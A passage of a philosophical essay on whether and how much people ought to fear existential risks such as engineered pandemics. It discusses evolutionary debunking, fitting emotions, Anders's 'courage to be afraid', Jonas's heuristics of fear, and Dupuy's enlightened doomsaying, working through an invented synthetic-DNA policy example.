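Roeser doesn't mention Blancke in her 2020 replies, but they contain a partial answer. She says that factual knowledge, logic and emotion are all fallible, and that people have to check each in a way that suits it. We use eyesight to correct eyesight when we walk closer and look again, and nobody calls that a vicious circle. But we can also check our eyes with a ruler, and the closest equivalent for emotions may be consistency. Someone who is indignant about untested DNA orders but indifferent to untested medicines can ask what the difference is. If she can't find one, at least one of her reactions is wrong.

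### Alarms that evolved to go off too often

Blancke also argues that fear and disgust evolved because they helped our ancestors survive, and that judging danger accurately was not always the best way to do that. Mistaking the wind for a predator wastes a little energy, but ignoring a real predator can be fatal. If being caught is 1,000 times as bad as running away for nothing, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000. An animal that followed this rule could be wrong nearly every time it ran and still do better than a calmer one.

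These emotions also respond to cues that mattered long ago. Blancke argues that people feel disgust at genetically modified food because it seems contaminated, although the evidence shows no harm to health. Many people fear nuclear power but hardly think about coal plants, which kill thousands every year. He concludes that emotions are a poor basis for policy on modern technologies, but he would still take emotions into account for democratic reasons and when communicating with the public.

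This is a strong argument against using one's feelings to estimate probabilities. Our ancestors never met an engineered virus that spreads for three weeks without symptoms, so people might easily be too calm about one. But a frightened reader may still be right to want precautions. An alarm that is usually false can be worth having when missing a real danger would do great harm, and no missed danger would do more harm than extinction. The reasoning that justified running from rustling leaves also justifies taking a 1% chance of extinction seriously, and a person can follow it without being afraid.

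The argument is weaker against emotions that concern fairness. Evolution also shaped our eyesight and reasoning, so an evolutionary origin doesn't by itself make a faculty unreliable. *The Evolutionary Debunker* defends sentimental realism, which holds that facts about value are objective but that we identify them using concepts tied to emotions. Even if that is right, our moral feelings probably developed in small groups whose members knew each other. We might expect them to be more reliable about a cheated neighbour than about people who will live in 500 years.

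### Whether a fear fits its object

Many criticisms of fear are about its effects, such as sleeplessness, despair or violence. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish an emotion's effects from whether it is fitting, meaning that it represents its object correctly. Fear is fitting only if its object is dangerous and its strength matches the danger, so terror at a mild danger isn't fitting.

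Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call it the moralistic fallacy to infer that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it. A cruel joke can be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh at it. They also imagine a rich, generous friend who would stop sharing his wealth if he suspected you of envying him. That gives you a good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions any less enviable.

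A reader whose fear of engineered viruses is ruining her sleep likewise has a good reason to fear them less, but the viruses are just as dangerous as before. The reverse mistake is to treat a fear's usefulness as evidence that it fits the danger. A campaigner who finds that frightened people sign more petitions has shown only that their fear helps the campaign. Nor does a fear fit the danger because it expresses admirable values, as some of the fears Kahan describes may do. Thunberg's defence of panic in a burning house, by contrast, was a claim that panic fits the danger.

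### How afraid a 1% risk should make us

Some fear seems fitting for a 1% chance of extinction, but it is very hard to say how much. One approach is to consider the danger to oneself. Spread over 75 years, a 1% risk is about 1 in 7,500 a year, which is roughly an American's yearly chance of dying in a road accident. Most people regard that as a reason to wear a seat belt but don't feel afraid each time they get into a car. If fear should match the danger to the person who feels it, mild concern would be fitting.

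Another approach is to consider the risk to everyone. The expected loss is then 80 million lives, about as many as the Second World War killed, and mild concern would seem much too little.

A scale of fear proportional to expected deaths doesn't work either, because the range of human fear is too small. Suppose the certain death of one child warrants 100 points of fear, about as much as a parent can feel. A 1% chance of extinction, or 80 million expected deaths, would then warrant eight billion points, which nobody could feel. If certain extinction warranted 100 points instead, a 1% chance of it would warrant one point. But the certain death of a child would then warrant only about a hundred-millionth of a point, and a parent's terror would count as wildly excessive.

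People also disagree about what the strength of fear should depend on. Some think it fitting to fear more for one's own children than for strangers, while others regard that as a limitation we can't help. Because fear comes and goes, even someone who knew how strong it should be would still have to decide how long to feel it.

We can still compare fears without an agreed scale for how much fear a given probability warrants. If fear should depend on probability at all, a person who feels exactly the same about a 0.01% chance of a disaster and an 8% chance of it is either too afraid or not afraid enough in at least one case.

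### How easily it could happen

The philosopher Lauren Ware challenges that last assumption. She proposes that emotion tracks how easily an outcome could occur rather than how probable it is. This fits a modal account of risk, which the philosopher Duncan Pritchard has defended. On this account, an event is a serious risk if a small change in actual circumstances would be enough to cause it.

How easily something could happen usually matches how probable it is, but the two can differ. Imagine two laboratories that store the virus. In the first, a computer draws a number between one and a million every day, and a fault in the lock releases the virus if the number is 417,203. In the second, six careful guards each break the rules one day in ten, independently of one another, and the virus gets out only if all six do so on the same day. The daily chance of a leak is one in a million in both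 laboratories (0.1⁶ for the guards). But a leak from the first requires only one number to be different, while a leak from the second requires six people to behave unusually at once. If Ware is right, it is fitting to be more afraid of the first.

Her proposal would make some apparent mistakes look more reasonable. For example, the heart rates of people waiting for an electric shock hardly depended on its probability. If fear should depend on how easily the feared event could happen, they may have responded correctly, since even the less probable shock could easily have happened.

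But a government with money to secure only one laboratory would have no reason to prefer the first. If there were a million laboratories of each kind, we would expect one leak a day from each group, and the deaths would be equally bad. Fear that tracks how easily a leak could happen would therefore be a poor guide to how much to spend, even if the fear were fitting. There is also no agreed measure of ease, and a vivid story can make it seem that a disaster could easily happen without showing that it could. Readers of Tom's story, for example, learn nothing about how many safeguards would have to fail before his family fell ill.

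### Where emotion enters the calculation

We can compare two policies on synthetic DNA to see what emotion can properly contribute. The losses below are invented, and we measure them in lives to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose screening would halve the risk, as before, but would also slow medical research enough to cause 100,000 deaths. The alternative is a total ban, which would remove the risk but cause 100 million deaths by depriving people of medicines.

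| Probability of extinction | Expected lives saved by screening (cost: 100,000) | Expected lives saved by a ban (cost: 100 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| 1% | 40 million | 80 million |
| 8% | 320 million | 640 million |

Screening is worth its cost at every estimate from the panel, so a frightened reader and a calm one should both support it. The ban is worth its cost at 8% but not at 1%, where it would save 80 million lives and lose 100 million. (A full analysis would compare the ban with screening as well as with doing nothing.)

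These figures count only the deaths of people alive now. The decision also depends on several other judgements, and emotion can properly inform some of them:

| Input | Can emotion properly inform it? |
|---|---|
| The 1% | No, once the evidence behind it is known |
| How much each policy lowers the risk | No |
| How many people would die | No |
| How bad those deaths would be | Yes |
| How bad it would be to lose all later generations | Yes, but most frightening stories leave them out |
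| Whether people have consented to the risk | No, but it can help us see why consent matters |
| Whether the people at risk also get the benefits | No, but it can help us see why an unfair distribution matters |
| The lives lost through slower research or missing medicines | Not their number, but how much they matter |

The first row covers cases where a feeling of unease reflects something a person has noticed but not yet considered. The last row is based on Sunstein's point that there are risks on every side. A patient who dies for lack of a medicine that the ban blocked also had a family, and she no more consented to the ban than Tom did to the virus. A writer could tell her story as movingly as Tom's.

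At a probability of 1%, the ban is worthwhile if the expected loss is more than a quarter larger than the table shows. A reader could support the ban because he thinks the end of all later generations makes extinction more than a quarter worse than the deaths alone. If a description of the future helped him see this, emotion has helped him judge something that the panel's figures left out. Another reader could support it because Tom's story raised her estimate of the probability from 1% to 5%, which is not a good reason.

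Roeser and Kahan might object that consent and fairness don't belong in a cost-benefit analysis. If it is wrong to expose people to a deadly risk for profit without asking them, a larger profit may not make it right. The analysis can give extra weight to unfair risks, but it can't easily represent a rule that forbids some of them outright. A government that took this view would use cost-benefit analysis to compare the policies it considers permissible.

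Emotion is also a better guide to whether something matters than to how much it matters. If losing later generations made extinction 125 times as bad as the deaths alone, the ban would break even at the panel's lowest estimate of 0.01% (125 × 800,000 = 100 million). Some philosophers think the factor is far larger, and others think those generations don't count at all. A moving account of the future may persuade a reader that the factor is above one, but people whose concern barely changes between 2,000 birds and 200,000 are unlikely to feel the difference between a factor of two and a factor of 125.

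## Whether we ought to make ourselves afraid

The philosophers Günther Anders, Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy thought that people fear too little when humanity's survival is at stake, and that they should work at fearing more. If people's concern hardly grows with the number of victims, they could instead decide to rely on it less.

### Anders and the courage to be afraid

Anders, a German Jewish philosopher, spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. In *Theses for the Atomic Age* (1962), which began as a 1959 discussion paper for students in Berlin, he argued that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. He called this the Promethean discrepancy. He also called us "inverted Utopians", because ordinary utopians can't build the better world they imagine, while we can't imagine what we are building.

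Picturing a killing helps to stop people from carrying it out. In an earlier essay, *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), Anders wrote that a person can repent of one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but that destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever". He called stimuli that are too large to produce a reaction "supraliminal", by analogy with the psychological term "subliminal" for those that are too small. His idea resembles psychic numbing, but Slovic asked why bystanders don't help, while Anders asked why so little restrains the people who press the button.

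Extinction is even harder to imagine. When somebody we love dies, we picture the world without them. To picture the end of humanity, Anders argued, we would have to remove that world too, including everyone who could remember the dead. This exercise may teach people more about extinction than picturing a burning city does. Schubert and colleagues found that people were more likely to think extinction uniquely bad after reading about the future that would be lost, though nobody seems to have tested Anders's exercise.

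Anders told his readers to "have the courage to be afraid", and to make themselves as afraid as the danger warranted. He thought the common view that they already lived in an age of anxiety was a cliché that kept them passive. He partly blamed the division of labour for their lack of fear, because people who regard the bomb as the business of politicians and generals leave the fear to them as well. Anders replied that nobody is more competent than anybody else on the end of the world. Some people have studied the probability of an accidental launch for years, so the claim is wrong on that question, but it is more plausible on whether anyone may risk everybody's life. His main target was the official who tells the public that it has no right to be afraid.

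Anders wanted people to fear for everyone, including later generations. This fear should drive them into the streets instead of under their beds, and it should not include fear of being called a coward. His description rules out much of what critics dislike about fear, but it doesn't explain how to produce the right kind. If Witte's model is correct, a frightened person goes into the streets only if she thinks something useful can be done there. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) describes Anders's proposal as a "product strike", in which workers would refuse to make nuclear weapons, but most of his readers didn't make them.

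Anders was also asking for more fear than anyone can feel. He expected people to fail repeatedly to feel it, and he thought each failure was useful because people could take it as a warning that their actions might have effects too large to fear.

Even a duty to try may seem strange, because people can't become afraid just by deciding to. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* argues that Thunberg was asking people to feel fear, not only to agree that it was justified. It interprets such a demand as a call for imaginative reflection that involves feeling. That reading suggests how a duty to try could make sense, because people can choose to picture a catastrophe even though they can't choose what they will feel when they do.

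### Jonas's two claims

Hans Jonas, a friend of Anders since they were students at Marburg, looked for an ethics suited to technologies that could end human life in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Its basic rule, as quoted in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004), is that the effects of our actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". To apply the rule, he recommended a "heuristics of fear" (a heuristic is an aid to discovery). The phrase covers two claims.

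One argument for making ourselves afraid is that people often find out what they value by imagining its loss. Hardly anyone thinks about clean air until something threatens it, and Jonas thought the same was true of humanity. Suppose a woman who restores cathedrals imagines a world in which no more children are born. She may no longer see the point of her work. She has then learned that the point depended on people who don't exist yet, which she might never have noticed otherwise.

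Imagining a loss can mislead us. A man who imagines losing a job he dislikes may stay in it because he pictures the empty week ahead and not the better job he might find. He can correct this by picturing the better job too. Someone who imagines extinction should likewise picture what people would have to give up to prevent it.

Jonas's other claim is that decisions should give more weight to a forecast of disaster than to a forecast of benefit when humanity's existence is at stake. According to Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*, he wrote that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become a stake in a gamble. He compared a new venture to shooting at a target, which people can miss in many ways and hit in only one. They can accept frequent misses in small matters, but not even one when they are risking everything.

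The comparison is weaker than it looks because we can't infer how probable bad outcomes are from how many there are. A good archer, for example, usually hits the target however many ways there are to miss it.

A reader can accept the claim about value and reject the one about decisions. Imagining a loss may give her a better idea of how bad the catastrophe would be, which is L in the inequality from the beginning, Δp × L > C. She can then weigh L against the probabilities and the costs as usual. Jonas's rule for decisions replaces this weighing, and an official could apply it from a checklist without feeling any fear.

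The two approaches lead to different conclusions about the ban on synthetic DNA. At the panel's lowest estimate, the ban would cause far more deaths than it prevented. Someone whom Jonas had persuaded to care about later generations might still oppose it, even if she thought losing those generations made extinction ten times as bad as the deaths alone. Jonas's rule would favour the ban, since the deaths it caused would not end humanity. Taken literally, the rule would favour the ban even if the risk of extinction were one in a trillion. Schell ran into the same difficulty with his infinite stake.

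### Dupuy and the flood that has already happened

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks people often know about a danger without believing in it. He sets out his remedy, "enlightened doomsaying", in a book translated as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022) and in a short essay, *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. In the essay he recalls Primo Levi asking why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination, even on the railway platform at Auschwitz. Levi quoted an old German saying that things which are not morally possible cannot exist, and more research would not persuade someone who disbelieves for that reason.

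Dupuy takes his remedy from a story by Anders. Noah is tired of predicting a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he dresses in sackcloth and ashes, which only the bereaved may wear. A crowd asks him who has died, and he answers that they have. When they ask when it happened, he says, "Tomorrow." He is mourning them today because nobody will be left to do it the day after tomorrow. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false".

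The paradox is that Noah persuades the carpenter to help by speaking of the flood as something that has already happened, but if they succeed, his prophecy will be untrue. Jonas had noticed that this is unfair to prophets, because people mock them when the disaster doesn't come, even though "to have been wrong may have been their merit".

When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, the warning may have helped prevent it, or it may have been a false alarm. Suppose governments respond to a warning by requiring screening, which cuts the risk of an extinction-level outbreak this century from 1% to 0.5%, and no such outbreak occurs. We would expect that result 99.5% of the time with screening and 99% without it. The likelihood ratio is about 1.005, so the absence of an outbreak would be almost no evidence that the warning had helped.

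On the ordinary view of time, there is no paradox. The future branches, and a warning is only a prediction of what will happen if people carry on as they are. Dupuy gives the example of traffic reports, which help prevent the jams they predict by steering drivers away from the busiest roads. But he thinks this view is part of the problem, since people who believe the future has many branches can always hope to end up on a safe one.

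He therefore asks people to think of the future as fixed, like the past. In this "projected time", they react to the future they expect, and their reaction brings about the future that actually arrives. The two have to match. In Noah's case they don't:

- If people expect to drown, they build an ark and survive.
- If people expect to survive, they build nothing and drown.

Neither expectation comes true once people act on it. Dupuy answers that the fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence until one of them happens. An essay in The Philosophical Salon applies this to nuclear deterrence. The future has to include all-out war, or the threat of it would deter nobody, but it also has to include the absence of war, or the two sides would be bound to destroy each other. Whichever happens will seem inevitable afterwards. Dupuy says we already think about tragedies this way, seeing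 Oedipus's killing of his father at a crossroads as both an accident and his fate.

In practice, this seems no different from saying that either outcome might happen. The carpenter had no reason to pick up his tools unless he thought that the ark might save him, in which case he believed in a branching future after all. Dupuy could reply that the difference lies in how the danger feels, but that is a prediction about psychology, and there is little evidence for it. In the experiment with endings to a climate story, telling people that it was too late did not change their belief that their actions mattered.

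People can get most of the benefit from a more modest exercise, in which they imagine that the catastrophe has happened and ask what they could have done to prevent it. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a similar exercise, the "premortem", to project teams. Participants don't have to believe that the project will fail.

### When both choices could end humanity

Sunstein objects that precaution forbids both an action and its alternative, and this objection applies to Jonas as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a book on the dangers of superintelligence, told New Humanist that any path to a really great future must eventually pass through superintelligence. If he is right, building it might kill everyone, and never building it would deprive humanity of most of its potential.

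Jonas can reply that his rule protects what already exists, and that failing to reach a paradise is not a loss of that kind. He allowed that a leader might stake everything to escape a terrible threat, but not to reach a wonderful future. Readers who count the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as an existential catastrophe will find this reply inadequate, because they see missing a great future as one of the disasters to avoid.

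A ban on staking humanity's existence doesn't help when both choices threaten extinction. Suppose that building a superintelligence carries a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that not building it carries a 2% chance of extinction from a plague the machine would have prevented. The ban rules out both choices. We could instead choose the smaller risk, which here means not building the machine. If the two figures were reversed, it would mean building it. This revised rule is sensible, but it depends on estimates of probability, which fear doesn't help us make.

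### Fear on purpose and the estimate of risk

Frightened people tend to give higher estimates of risk, so someone who frightens herself deliberately may be corrupting her own judgement. In defence, a summary published by STIAS, a research institute in South Africa, argues that the usual rules of cost-benefit analysis handle catastrophes badly, and that the rough methods of non-experts, perhaps including Jonas's, can sometimes be more reliable. They could be more reliable for deciding how to act, but that gives no reason to trust a frightened person's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

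Jonas can avoid most of the problem. Giving more weight to a bad forecast when deciding is different from believing it. A jury can acquit a defendant because of reasonable doubt without thinking he is innocent. A reader who wants to learn what would be lost in extinction can also write down her estimate of its probability before she starts imagining it, and keep that estimate afterwards.

Dupuy is more open to this objection because he asks people to treat the disaster as part of a fixed future. At the panel's estimate of 1%, the ban on synthetic DNA would cause more deaths than it prevents. If extinction were certain without the ban, the ban would save eight billion lives. Someone who adopted Dupuy's attitude would therefore readily support the ban, even though it would be the wrong choice at 1% if only deaths are counted.

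### Emergency powers

The article in New Humanist warns that fear can lead democracies to adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that people often regret this once the fear has passed. Critics can point to Jonas, who suggested that halting an ecological crisis might require tyranny and even a noble lie, a falsehood that rulers tell for the public's good. On a sympathetic reading, he was making a frightening forecast so that people would change willingly before somebody forced them to.

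Anders went further in an imaginary interview he wrote in 1986, in which he denied being a pacifist and called for people "to annihilate the danger by putting the annihilators in danger". This is hard to reconcile with his 1957 argument that no group may claim special authority over actions that could end the world. A person who decides alone that the emergency entitles him to use violence is claiming that kind of authority for himself.

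These are good reasons to limit what frightened people may do, but they don't show that the fear is mistaken. New Humanist proposes that laws on AI should be debated in public, open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. It rates the European Union's AI Act fairly well by these standards, except that the Act has no clauses that would make it expire unless legislators renewed it. A law on DNA screening that legislators had to vote to renew every five years could meet all these standards.

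The drawback of putting an expiry date on emergency powers is that they can lapse while the danger remains. Anders pointed out that even if governments destroyed every nuclear weapon, people would still know how to make them, so the danger would last as long as humanity did. But a permanent danger is more a reason to oppose emergency powers than to support them. They are usually justified as temporary, and a government that invoked them against a permanent danger would never have to give them up.

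### Living with it

Anders thought that people should stay afraid for as long as the danger lasts, which he believed would be forever. He wanted his readers' first thought every morning to be "Atom". This could be very bad advice for an anxious person.

Nate Soares advised people not to match their mood to the state of the world, years before he and Yudkowsky published their book predicting everyone's death. Many people, he wrote, seem to have an internal "grim-o-meter" and feel obliged to set it by how bad things are. But the meter has only about seven to twelve settings, too few for a world with billions of people and a future that might be lost. Anyone who tried to match it honestly would be stuck at the maximum, and rescaling the meter so that it moved would make their mood swing with distant events that had little to do with their life.

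Soares thinks the purpose of grimness is to help people concentrate when the work in front of them gets harder, and that they should relax when it gets easier. In his view, a person can still look at how bad things are, draw resolve from it, and then go and enjoy a picnic.

This is advice about which moods are useful, so it leaves open whether constant fear would be fitting. It is also compatible with much of what Anders and Jonas wanted, since people can imagine extinction for an hour before they vote on a law or choose a career without having to think about it every day. Roeser, who wants emotions to start a debate, could accept that too.

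But Soares's advice suits people who already have work to do on the problem. Anders was writing for people who had left the bomb to politicians and generals. If they became grim only when their own work required it, they might never think about the bomb.
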